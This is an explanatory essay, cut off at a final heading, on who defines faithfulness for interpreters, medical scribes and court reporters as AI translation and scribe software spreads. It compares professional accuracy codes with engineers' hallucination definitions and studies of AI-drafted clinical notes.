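# Who defines faithfulness when domain professionals and machine-learning engineers disagree

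## What does it mean for a rendering of someone's words to be faithful?

Interpreters, medical scribes and court reporters each produce a version of what someone else has said, and other people then act on that version. An interpreter says it in another language, a medical scribe turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note, and a court reporter takes down testimony word by word. The original speech or text is the *source*, and the version they produce is the *rendering*. A rendering is *faithful* to the extent that it agrees with its source.

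All three occupations have rules about what such agreement requires. Software does a growing share of this work, and the engineers who build it have their own measures of whether an output agrees with its input. A rendering can score well on the engineers' measure and still break the professional rule, or the reverse.

### The three jobs and the software now doing them

Interpreters work between people who do not share a language, and their work has the most serious consequences in courts, hospitals and police stations. The American Translators Association warns clients in *Professional Medical Interpreters* (2026) that being bilingual does not by itself make someone a qualified interpreter. Speech translation software turns speech in one language into speech or text in another. In November 2026 the German company DeepL (2026) launched Aure v2, a model for live voice translation. DeepL said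 that in its internal tests the model had half the median delay of the previous version and higher quality than six competing systems. EconoTimes noted in *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) that DeepL did not name the six systems, describe the testing method or say what it had counted as an error. The quality claim is hard to interpret without a definition of error, because an interpreter and an engineer may well count different things.

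Hospitals and courts are already testing or considering AI translation. Monash Health, an Australian hospital network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a live translation system that it is developing with the company Heidi, at first in ten languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI translators to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). The court in Orange County, California, has been more careful, even though its task, translating written documents, is easier. It adapted a Microsoft translation product, hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output, tracked the errors and put disclaimers on the translated documents.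 The National Center for State Courts presents the project as a model for other courts in *Navigating AI in court translation*.

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to check. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 18% used it for translation, up from 14%. The first category includes more than AI scribes. A trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with doctors' usual ways of writing notes. Both improved some measures of burnout, but both still produced what Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, calls "clinically significant inaccuracies". Calling an inaccuracy clinically significant requires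 someone to judge whether that discrepancy between consultation and note could affect a patient's care.

Court reporters transcribe hearings and depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. Texas law describes the job as making a "verbatim record" in shorthand, a transcript that gives the words as spoken and not only their sense. The phrase came before the Texas Supreme Court in a dispute over Skribe.ai, a company that records depositions over Zoom or a similar program and runs speech-to-text software on the recording. A human transcriptionist who is not a certified court reporter helps prepare the transcript. In *In re Patrick Hughey*, Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) declined to decide whether the service should be called "A.I." and remarked that speech-to-text is hardly new. A shortage of court reporters helps explain the demand for such services. In California,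 two legal nonprofits told the state's supreme court that the shortage had become a "crisis" and asked it to let low-income litigants have an electronic recording when no reporter is available, as Law360 reported in *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*.

### Omission, addition and distortion

A rendering can depart from its source in three basic ways. Suppose a witness says "the red car hit me". "The car hit me" contains an *omission*, because it leaves out the colour. "The red car sped up and hit me" contains an *addition*, because the witness never said that the car sped up. "The blue car hit me" contains a *distortion*, because it changes the colour.

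Applying these categories requires first deciding what in the source counts. An interpreter replaces every word the speaker used, so the interpretation has to be compared with the original on meaning and manner. A medical note leaves out most of the conversation on purpose, so no note could be faithful if every missing word counted as an omission error. In a court reporter's transcript, though, one missing word may be an error.

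Engineers reached similar categories by studying automatic summarization. Much of their usage goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, in which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google Research (2020) studied systems that compress a news article into one sentence. They said that a summary contains a "hallucination" if any part of it lacks support in the article, and divided hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the source. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan, and a system's summary called Khan a former mayor, which the article did not support. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the source, as when another system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

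Trained annotators judged 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 BBC articles, with three annotators per summary. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. The systems tested are long out of date, so the percentage is a poor guide to current products, but the study's definitions have lasted much better.

An intrinsic hallucination roughly corresponds to the professional category of distortion, and an extrinsic one to addition, but neither corresponds to omission. The definition covers only what the summary contains, and the researchers told their annotators to ignore every other aspect of its quality. This is sensible for one-sentence summaries, which have to leave out nearly everything. Applied to medical notes, it has the odd result that failing to mention a patient's penicillin allergy does not count as a hallucination.

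The 2020 definition is also looser than some professionals could accept. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrase, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucination, but a court reporter's job is to record testimony without paraphrasing it.

### Faithful, factual and honest

The Goldsmith example shows why faithfulness needs to be distinguished from truth. The article never gave the year of the election, but a language model's summary and the sentence a BBC journalist wrote to introduce the piece both put it in 2016. Both summaries had added a true fact that was not in the source.

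Faithfulness is agreement between a rendering and its source, whereas *factuality* is agreement between a statement and the world. Maynez and colleagues reported "no consensus" among researchers on whether a summary may include true additions. They favoured allowing additions that are correct given the document and background knowledge, but their data give some reason for caution, since more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. Whether a correct addition is acceptable also depends on the setting. Adding the right year to a news summary does the reader no harm, but when an interpreter adds a date to a witness's testimony, the jury hears evidence the witness never gave, even if the date is correct.

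*Honesty* is a third property, and it belongs to whoever makes the rendering. An honest interpreter conveys what she believes the speaker said and does not pass off anything else as the speaker's words. In the standard example, a witness who was at the scene lies and says he was at home, and the interpreter renders this accurately. His statement is false, but the rendering is faithful and the interpreter is honest, because she vouches only that these were his words.

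There are other cases in which a rendering has some of the three properties but not all of them. An interpreter who mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" is honest, but her rendering is unfaithful. If she knows that the accident happened on a Tuesday and quietly corrects the witness's "Monday", the jury hears a true statement, but her rendering is unfaithful and she has misled the court about what the witness knows. A medical scribe who copies a diagnosis from an old chart into today's note, as though the patient had mentioned it at that visit, misleads readers in much the same way, even if the diagnosis is right.

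Honesty has a less obvious meaning for software, which may have no beliefs about what a speaker said, but part of the idea still applies. When a recording is unclear, a transcript can mark the passage as inaudible or present a guess as the speaker's words. Even if the guess is correct, the reader cannot tell that it was a guess.

### One sentence about warfarin

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I don't, uh, I don't take the warfarin now." Warfarin prevents blood clots and is often prescribed to people at risk of a stroke. Four possible renderings of the patient's sentence follow. Where an interpreter is involved, the English wording stands for its equivalent in the listener's language.

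| Rendering | Court reporter | Interpreter | Clinician, reading the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full line:** "I don't, uh, I don't take the warfarin now." | Accepts it: these are the words as spoken. | Accepts it: the listener gets both the statement and the hesitation. | Rejects it as a chart entry: the stumble takes up room and has no bearing on treatment. |
| **Cleaned line:** "I don't take the warfarin now." | Rejects it: the false start was part of what the speaker said. | Would often accept it in a clinic but rejects it in court, where hesitation may affect whether a jury believes the speaker. | Accepts it: the medical content is all there. |
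| **Note:** "Not taking warfarin." | Rejects it: nobody spoke these words. | Rejects it: the patient spoke in the first person, and this is a report about the patient. | Accepts it: three words give the next prescriber the main fact. |
| **Faulty line:** "I don't, uh, I do take the warfarin now." | Rejects it: the patient never said "do". | Rejects it: the line reverses the meaning. | Rejects it: a colleague would believe that the patient has protection against clots. |

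Practitioners would dispute some of these cells. Court reporters, for instance, differ on whether a bare "uh" belongs in a transcript. Still, the faulty line is the only rendering on which all three give the same verdict. It is also the altered version closest to the source, measured by words changed. It changes one word out of nine, while the cleaned line drops three and the note keeps hardly any of the wording. The error is also hard to catch by reading, because "I don't, uh, I do" looks like an ordinary mid-sentence correction.

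In *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal criminal case in Michigan, the government supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview, which no court reporter had checked. In the transcript the suspect said, "But I need to have an attorney here", while on the recording he asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The one-word difference mattered because police must stop an interrogation once a suspect clearly asks for a lawyer, and the defendant wanted the court to exclude his statements. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the audio, corrected the line and ruled that Smith had made no clear request. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026), that review kept the error out of the decision. If the transcript had been the only record, the judge would have had a much harder question to answer.

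The note is the more debatable case because it loses information. The patient said "*the* warfarin" and "now", which suggests an earlier prescription and a change. "Not taking warfarin" could equally describe a patient who never had the drug. A doctor deciding whether to restart treatment would want to know which it was, and might fairly call the missing "now" an omission. "Stopped warfarin" would record the change, but it would be an inference, since the patient did not quite say that.

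The note also turns something the patient said into a statement about what the patient does. If the patient takes warfarin every day under a brand name without realising it, the note is faithful to the conversation but wrong about the patient. "Patient reports not taking warfarin" would be true either way. Whether a scribe, human or software, should write the longer version depends on whether the note is meant to record the conversation or the patient's condition, and working doctors generally want it to do both.

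Whether a rendering is faithful depends on its use as well as its wording, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, an *Irish Times* column, argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That is reasonable if the places differ only in the difficulty or urgency of the work. But a rendering that removes a speaker's hesitation can serve an emergency doctor and still fail a court that needs to hear it.

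The people best placed to notice an error often cannot check for one. In the Texas case, the witness read, corrected and certified the transcript of her deposition, but a patient who speaks through an interpreter or an app usually cannot tell whether the doctor heard "do" or "don't". Someone else has to set the standard on the patient's behalf. The candidates include the interpreters' profession, the hospital that buys the system, the regulator and the engineers who choose the score that a model trains on. Any of them would first have to decide whether a rendering should be faithful to the words, the meaning or the patient's condition, and whose use it should serve.

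## What do interpreters' codes require?

Codes of conduct for US court interpreters require them to be faithful to the speaker's meaning, even if they have to change the words. The codes define meaning broadly, so an interpreter must convey swearing, rambling, hesitation and obvious mistakes. Healthcare interpreters follow similar rules but have more freedom to step into the conversation. Conference interpreters may condense a speech when time is short.

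### The accuracy rule in court

Under the *Florida Rules for Certification and Regulation of Spoken Language Court Interpreters*, an interpreter must render what people say "without altering, omitting, summarizing, or adding anything", and without explaining it. The committee explains in its notes that the English version of the proceedings must reflect precisely what a non-English speaker said, and that this person must be on an equal footing with people who understand English. It concludes that interpreters must "conserve every element of information" in the original.

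Each reason corresponds to a harm that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which certifies interpreters for the federal courts, describes in its *Examinee Handbook* (2024). If an interpretation is inaccurate, the judge and jury may hear incomplete or distorted evidence, and a defendant may misunderstand what is happening.

Under Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary*, equal footing means that a person with limited English should understand as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence would. This standard sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) forbids interpreters to simplify a statement even when they believe the listener cannot follow it. The listener can ask the lawyer or the court for an explanation, through the interpreter.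 The rule may seem harsh on a defendant who is too intimidated to ask, but if the interpreter quietly simplified a lawyer's advice, the simplified version might be wrong, and the lawyer would never learn that the client had not understood the original.

Most of the detailed rules follow from the same two aims. The examples below come mainly from California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025), and the last one comes from Nevada. The codes seldom state the harm each rule is meant to prevent, so the third column is partly inference.

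| What the speaker does | What the interpreter must do | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks formally or coarsely | Keep the register, meaning the level and style of speech: "gentleman" does not become "guy", and profanity stays profane | Jurors misjudge the speaker's character, or a threat loses its force |
| Repeats things, starts again or uses fillers | Keep all of it: a "very large, gigantic, enormous car" keeps its three adjectives | A hesitant witness sounds sure, or an excitable one sounds measured |
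| Fails to answer the question | Render the answer as it stands | The lawyer does not notice the evasion and moves on |
| Makes a mistake | Interpret the mistake | The witness gets help that an English-speaking witness would not get |
| Says "20 kilos" | Leave the figure in kilos | The record contains a number the witness never gave |
| Says "It was not abnormal" | Keep the double negative | "It was normal" commits the witness to a firmer claim |
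| Shouts obscenities at a witness, damaging his own defence | Interpret them for the court | The interpreter starts protecting one side |

"Every element" does not include acting out the speaker's emotions. If a witness weeps, an interpreter in Nevada conveys the sadness by tone of voice but does not weep too, because the judge and jury can already see the tears and imitation might look like mockery.

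### When a literal rendering is unfaithful

The commentaries in Florida, Indiana and Nevada warn, in almost the same words, against literal interpretation where it would distort the meaning. Suppose that in a theft trial a Spanish-speaking witness says of the defendant, "Pues, lo agarraron con las manos en la masa, ¿no?" The idiom means that somebody caught him in the act, but a word-for-word interpretation would be "Well, they grabbed him with his hands in the dough, no?"

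That rendering could mislead a juror because "dough" is English slang for money. The juror might think the witness was describing the defendant with his hands in the cash. The interpreter would have translated each word correctly but added evidence the witness never gave, since the witness said nothing about where the defendant's hands were.

"Well, they caught him red-handed, right?" is faithful. It replaces the Spanish image with an English one of similar meaning and informality. It also keeps "well", the unidentified "they" and the final "right?", which makes the claim a little less certain. "The police caught him stealing" might read better in a summary of the case, but it adds the police and the stealing, which the witness didn't mention, and removes the uncertainty.

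California Courts tell interpreters to translate an idiom literally when it has no equivalent. If a culturally specific term has no translation, interpreters leave it in the original language, spell it for the court reporter and let the judge or a lawyer ask what it means. In Florida, the interpreter can ask the court's permission to explain. Both approaches keep the interpreter's explanations out of the testimony. Translating idioms literally carries some risk, however, because it depends on someone in the room noticing that a phrase sounds odd. "Hands in the dough" might prompt a question, or it might pass as slang.

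### Ambiguity and the interpreter's own mistakes

An interpreter should preserve ambiguity when the other language allows it. "I saw the man with the binoculars" leaves open who had the binoculars, and a Spanish version can too. But the Spanish phrase "su coche" can mean his car, her car, their car or your car, and English has no natural phrase that covers all four. In that situation, California Courts require the interpreter to ask for clarification before interpreting. If she guessed "his car", the record would show a definite statement about whose car it was, and nobody else in the courtroom would know she had guessed.

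The same guide forbids guessing at words the interpreter did not hear or understand. In Florida, a judge may order an interpreter to translate an audio recording live in court, which is hard to do well. The interpreter should comply but state on the record that she cannot certify the translation's accuracy.

Interpreters must also disclose their own errors. In Indiana, an interpreter who discovers a mistake while still at the witness stand must identify herself and correct it at once. If the testimony has finished, she asks for a conference with the judge and lawyers, explains the problem and puts the correction on the record. Errors can do harm because lawyers may already be basing further questions on an answer the witness never gave.

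The correction has to make clear whose mistake it was. California's sample wording does this rather badly: "When the witness said 'house,' they meant to say 'cottage.'" The sentence opens with the interpreter's wish to correct the record, but a juror could easily conclude that the witness misspoke. "The witness said 'cottage'; the interpreter mistakenly said 'house'" would remove the doubt.

Other people can also challenge a rendering. A California interpreter who receives a challenge should ask for a recess, research the point and then either correct the record or stand by the original version. Under the Indiana Courts' procedure for disputes that continue, the judge first decides, away from the jury, whether the alleged error is substantial enough to matter. If it could be prejudicial, the judge hears evidence from both lawyers, the interpreter and any other experts the court selects. The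 interpreter counts as an expert witness, but the judge, who may not speak the language, makes the final ruling on the correct interpretation.

Interpreters may need to disclose an omission even when someone has asked for it. When a lawyer in a California civil case asks the interpreter not to interpret objections, the interpreter can state for the record that she is leaving them out at that lawyer's request. Florida interpreters must refuse requests, even from court officers, to alter or omit anything said on the record, unless the court directs otherwise on the record.

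### More freedom to intervene in healthcare

*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) is still the national standard for US medical interpreters. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people before publishing it. Its accuracy rule, which resembles the courts' rule, requires interpreters to render all messages without adding, omitting or substituting anything, even when a remark seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. Interpreters must also keep the speaker's register and correct their own errors.

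An earlier document, *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, is less strict. It commits the interpreter to understanding the message fully and to "retain the essential elements" in the other language. An interpreter could reasonably read "essential" as permission to drop a patient's small talk. The 2005 standards don't allow this, which protects the patient when an interpreter misjudges what is medically relevant, for example by mistaking a remark about a new herbal tea for small talk.

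The larger difference from court interpreting is that a medical interpreter can speak for herself without a judge's permission. She can ask a speaker to slow down, or tell everyone that she did not understand and is asking for an explanation. If a doctor uses a technical term, she should not replace it with a simpler one unless the patient's language has no equivalent, but she may ask the doctor to put it another way. She also alerts both sides to significant cultural misunderstandings. In NCIHC's example, a clinician asks a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a medicine by mouth, and the interpreter points out the possible conflict. Otherwise, the patient might not take the medicine and the clinician might not find out.

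This extra freedom makes sense because doctor and patient normally want the same outcome. In a trial, an intervention that helps a witness can hurt the other side.

NCIHC is revising its rules and has collected feedback on the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*. The draft relies more on the interpreter's judgement. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes an "outcome-based" approach, in which interpreters consider how an action would serve the profession's values in the particular encounter. In the 2005 example, an interpreter corrects the omission of an important word as soon as possible. In NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* for the draft, interpreters ask themselves how important the error is and whether this is the right time to correct it.

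There is a good case for that change. Interrupting a family as they learn that a relative is dying, just to swap one near-synonym for another, could do more harm than the error. But the change leaves the interpreter who made the mistake to decide how much it matters, and she is not usually a clinician. The draft does limit her discretion, because NCIHC's *Core Values* treats leaving one's own mistakes uncorrected as a form of harm to avoid.

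Another example shows how an interpreter can contribute something without breaking the rule against additions. In NCIHC's *Supplements* to the draft, an interpreter wonders whether it is safe for a patient to take two blood thinners. She asks the clinician, then interprets her question for the patient so that both know what she has raised. She does not attribute the question to anyone else. If she had added it to her interpretation of the patient's words, the clinician would have thought that the patient was worried.

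### Condensing at conferences

Conference interpreters usually interpret while the speaker is still talking, and they treat condensing as part of the skill. A delegate might say, "Thank you, Madam Chair, for giving me the floor, and allow me to begin by congratulating you most warmly on your election." An interpreter who has fallen behind could reduce this to "Thank you, Madam Chair, and congratulations on your election." This omits some ceremony but saves a few seconds, so the interpreter is less likely to miss the proposal that follows. The interpreter must still keep the proposal's conditions and figures.

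The shorter version contains omissions by the courts' standard. Court interpreters often have to work at the same speed, so time pressure does not explain the difference. Indiana interpreters may summarize proceedings only when the court tells them to, for example during a private discussion between the judge and lawyers. An interpreter who cannot keep up is supposed to report the problem, and courts can assign two interpreters who take turns.

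A conference interpreter can often tell which words are only a formality. In a trial, though, a lawyer may ask a witness an hour later why he said "most warmly", even if the phrase sounded empty at the time.

### How examiners test fidelity

US court examiners check only a sample of the elements in a long passage, because no examiner can check whether a candidate has conserved every one. Test writers choose certain words and phrases in a script based on real court material as *scoring units*. Raters then listen to a recording of the candidate and mark each unit correct or incorrect.

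The federal oral exam has five parts. Consecutive interpreting, in which the speaker pauses for the interpreter, counts for 35% of the grade. Simultaneous interpreting of a lawyer's speech counts for 30%, and of a witness's testimony 15%. Two sight translations, in which the candidate reads a document aloud in the other language, count for 10% each. The pass mark is 80%. Candidates receive one cumulative grade, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*, and the exam exists only for Spanish and English.

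The Administrative Office of the United States Courts divides its scoring units into three groups. Grammar and usage account for 27%, and vocabulary, including legal terms and idioms such as "red-handed", for 45%. The remaining 28% test "conservation", which covers register, names and numbers, words that add emphasis, and words easily lost because of their position, such as a question tacked onto the end of a sentence. The final "¿no?" in the theft example is an example of this last kind.

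Many states use exams from the National Center for State Courts. Its *Court Interpreter Oral Examination* (2012, revised 2020) describes 75 scoring units for simultaneous interpreting, 90 for consecutive and 50 for sight translation. Candidates need at least 70% on each part, so they can get 22, 27 and 15 units wrong respectively, or 64 out of 215, and still pass. Some states have stricter requirements. Delaware Courts' *Court Interpreter Program*, for example, requires 70% on each of the two sight translations separately.

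The passing score is best understood as a threshold for what the examiners call minimal competence. It does not mean that a certified interpreter gets 30% of ordinary speech wrong, because test writers include traps such as false cognates, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. However, the simultaneous passage runs at about 120 words a minute, which the National Center for State Courts calls much slower than most courtroom speech.

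The method also differs from the codes in what it counts. Raters mark each unit right or wrong without weighting for severity, so a serious error counts the same as a minor one. The examiners' examples include "June 15" for "June 16", and "yes" for "yeah", which has the same meaning but makes a different impression. Each error loses one unit, although the wrong date could destroy an alibi. Because raters score only the preselected units, an invented detail that falls between two of them would apparently not lower the score, even though the codes forbid additions as firmly as omissions.

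Examiners accept that a phrase can have several good translations. In the state system, two raters score each unit independently and then compare results. If they disagree, they consult a record of renderings that earlier raters accepted or rejected, then dictionaries, and sometimes a third person. The candidate gets the benefit of any remaining doubt, so one rater's considered approval is enough. In the federal exam, three raters score each part and a lead rater checks their work.

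Candidates could be tempted to practise for the scoring units instead of the job. The Oregon Judicial Department advises them not to worry about the units, because worrying takes energy away from interpreting.

Even so, 89% of people who take New Jersey's oral exam fail, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Application to Take the New Jersey Court Interpreter Oral Examination* (2025). The state allows some of those who come close to work as "conditionally approved" interpreters for up to two years while they retake the sections they failed. A defendant may therefore depend on an interpreter who has not yet reached 70% in every mode of interpreting.

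## What must a medical note keep, change and leave out?

A clinician who writes up a visit should leave out most of the patient's digressions, whereas a court interpreter must keep a witness's. The next person to open the chart may have only a few minutes to learn what is wrong, how the clinician knows and what should happen next. The note must also include things nobody said, such as what the clinician felt when she pressed on the patient's abdomen and what she concluded from it.

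### From conversation to SOAP note

Many clinicians write *SOAP notes*, named for the initials of their four parts. The subjective part covers what the patient reports, and the objective part covers examination findings and test results. The assessment gives the clinician's view of the problem, and the plan sets out what to do about it.

Suppose a patient says, "My left leg's been killing me since we flew back from Australia on Friday. Beautiful place, dreadful flight. Oh, and I don't take the warfarin now." The doctor measures both calves without comment, finds the left one larger and says she would like a scan today, just to be on the safe side. Her note might read:

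- Subjective: Left leg pain since long-haul flight on Friday. Reports no longer taking warfarin.
- Objective: Left calf circumference 3 cm greater than right.
- Assessment: Possible deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a leg vein).
- Plan: Ultrasound of left leg today.

The note leaves out the scenery but keeps the flight, because sitting still for many hours raises the risk of a clot. A scribe who took the whole remark for small talk would have left out a useful clue. The measurement and the suspected diagnosis are the most important lines in the note, but neither is on the recording, so anyone who checked the note against the audio alone would have to call both additions. The source of a medical note is the whole visit, including the doctor's thinking, and a microphone picks up only part of that.

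*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from doctors who tried an AI scribe at an Australian hospital. One said that some parts always needed adding "because I don't necessarily say everything". Another explained that patients hear a general outline of a scan result, while their family doctor wants the precise terms.

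*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses. Some passages counted in more than one category. Only 7% involved a swap between everyday and clinical vocabulary.

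In those swaps, "pain" became "myalgia", the term for muscle pain, and "she's doing okay" became "patient reports stable condition". Interpreters' codes would forbid both as changes of register. Changing "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" goes further, because a bulging disc is a different and usually less alarming condition. That edit may well have made the note more accurate about the patient's spine, but it also removed a hint that somebody thought the spine was falling apart.

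Clinicians also adjusted how certain the note sounded. They changed "due to" to "likely due to". After a negative blood panel, one replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, with a suspected drug reaction. Some deleted the patient's own theories, such as a belief that her symptoms came from her thyroid. Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they could not tell whether an edit corrected the software's mistake, added something that had not been said, or just reflected the clinician's preference.

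A note can have all four parts and still be incomplete. *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool* describes trainees' SOAP notes that are well structured but lack the thinking behind the assessment and plan, or the patient's preferences. The example above has the same weakness. "Possible deep vein thrombosis, given one-sided swelling, a recent long flight and no current warfarin" would let a colleague check the reasoning.

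### What a human scribe may write

US doctors delegated note-writing to human scribes long before they delegated it to software. *Medical Scribes and Patient Safety* (Woodcock and Bergstrom, 2019) found that scribes needed no certification and had no common training standard or standard job description.

The main guidance on scribes comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. According to I.M. Matters' *Scribes* (2012), the early version was strict. A scribe could record only the physician's dictation or activities and help with tasks such as tracking down laboratory results, but could not work independently or handle verbal orders. One physician worried most about scribes questioning patients before the doctor arrived, because "the gold is in the history". Whoever takes the history decides which answers to follow up, which is part of diagnosis. An AAPC coding newsletter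 allowed a possible exception for routine background, such as family history and a checklist of symptoms, which Medicare let any ancillary staff record.

In 2018 The Joint Commission relaxed its position. Its *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* allows nurses and other licensed staff to act as scribes, and any scribe may enter an order at the clinician's direction. A scribe without authority to submit the order must leave it pending until someone with that authority has verified it. The commission encourages scribes to repeat orders back, especially for new medicines. The safety problems it lists include scribes using the physician's log-in and clinicians failing to check what a scribe has entered.

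In its 2012 guidance, the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), which represents people who manage medical records, told medical assistants to sign in and out of separate roles when they switched between scribing and clinical work. It warned of legal trouble if one person did both jobs in the same visit. The AMA, the US doctors' association, replies that switching log-ins may sometimes be impractical or unnecessary.

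Signing is the last step. The scribe might sign a statement like the one in the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *5 Tips for Use of Medical Scribes*, which names the scribe and says that they worked for the doctor and in the doctor's presence. The clinician then takes responsibility for the content. The malpractice insurer MLMIC, drawing on AHIMA's advice, recommends in its *Risk Management Tip* that clinicians confirm in writing that they were present, reviewed the entry and verified its accuracy. ACEP, the emergency physicians' association, says in its *Scribe FAQ* that Medicare's reviewers look only for the treating clinician's signature, which affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided".

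A doctor who signs a note vouches for its account of the care, while an interpreter vouches only for the words. If a doctor says "left knee" by mistake while examining the right one, an interpreter must translate it as "left", but the doctor should sign a note that says "right". A scribe's note can therefore match the conversation exactly and still need correcting.

These rules suit a scribe who writes down what the clinician decides, but AI scribes often draft the assessment and plan themselves. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, had a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The software wrongly recorded the patient as a vegetarian. The Joint Commission's original rule would have barred a human scribe from drawing that conclusion, even if it had been correct.

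### The PDQI-9

Clinicians often grade notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). A rater scores the note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on each of nine items, for a total between 9 and 45. The descriptions below mostly follow the wording in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025). The last column is an interpretation of what each judgement requires.

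| Item | The ideal note | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Reflects the latest information | The rest of the patient's record |
| Accurate | Is true, with nothing incorrect in it | The facts about the patient and the visit |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient | What came up, and how much it mattered |
| Useful | Is highly relevant and offers valuable information or analysis | What the next reader needs |
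| Organized | Has a structure that makes the patient's course easy to follow | Mainly the note itself |
| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous | Mainly the note itself |
| Succinct | Is brief and does not repeat itself | Mainly the note itself |
| Synthesized | Shows that the author understands the patient's condition and can plan care | Clinical medicine |
| Internally consistent | Has no part that contradicts or ignores another | The note itself |

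*Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2017, accepted 2012) reports a test by the instrument's developers, in which two groups of physicians rated admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries with good agreement between raters. Some items are harder to apply than others. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of veterans' clinics, dropped the item "useful" because the researchers could not determine what "extremely relevant" meant.

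None of the nine items measures faithfulness itself. "Accurate" measures whether the note is true, which is factuality. Because every item has equal weight, a note with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 41 out of 45. A rater who noticed that the note was false would presumably mark it down for usefulness as well, but a rater without the recording might not notice.

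Researchers who study AI scribes have addressed this gap. The version that Memon and colleagues used has an extra item requiring a note to be "free from hallucination", with only information that a reader can verify against the transcript. This item tests faithfulness only to the conversation, so someone applying it strictly would penalize the doctor in the earlier example for writing down the calf measurement.

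### Eleven AI scribes against 18 clinicians

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a comparison for the US veterans' health system in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They recorded five simulated primary care visits, with trained actors playing the patients. According to Federal Practitioner, the cases were acute low back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of heart failure. Two recordings had accented English, one had background noise and one had speech through a medical mask.

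UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and three clinicians each wrote a note from the recording of each case. The three for each case came from a group of 18 clinicians that included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Six of 30 raters scored each note on a ten-item PDQI-9 with a maximum of 50 points, without knowing which notes came from software.

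The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for back pain, at 43.8 points to 20.3. The lowest possible score is 10, and the AI notes for that visit averaged about two out of five on each item. Across all cases, the AI notes trailed most on thoroughness (by 1.23 points), organization (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), each rated on a five-point scale, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026).

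Two other studies that used versions of the same instrument found the reverse on thoroughness. Palm and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI scribe company Suki, compared its notes with specialists' notes for 97 real visits. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 to 3.80) and much lower for succinctness (3.72 to 4.40), and the overall averages were almost equal. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. In the Australian trial, AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, but only 18 pairs of notes were compared, and one senior clinician on the project team judged them.

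The audio may explain part of the difference. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, whereas Reddy's team deliberately included noise and a mask and saw wider gaps there. The Australian clinicians had also written their notes during ordinary clinics, while Reddy's clinicians worked from recordings with no patients waiting. Software could plausibly write a fuller note than a hurried doctor but a thinner one than a doctor with time to spare. Palm's team also tested a single product, while Reddy's contracts with the vendors ruled out conclusions about any particular one, so the average of eleven could hide a scribe that did well or very badly.

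*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI with professional scribes, whom Reddy's team did not include, across 710 emergency visits. When physicians used the AI, note quality was similar for adults but lower for children, and the physicians had to write more of the note themselves than with a human scribe.

A bigger limitation is that the raters saw unedited drafts. Reddy and colleagues say that clinicians should treat AI notes as drafts, and the version that matters to a patient is the one the doctor has corrected in the chart. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow, told Federal Practitioner that research on the quality of these corrected notes was missing. The Irvine study includes final notes, but its researchers did not check whether the notes were correct.

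### Which errors physicians rated as dangerous

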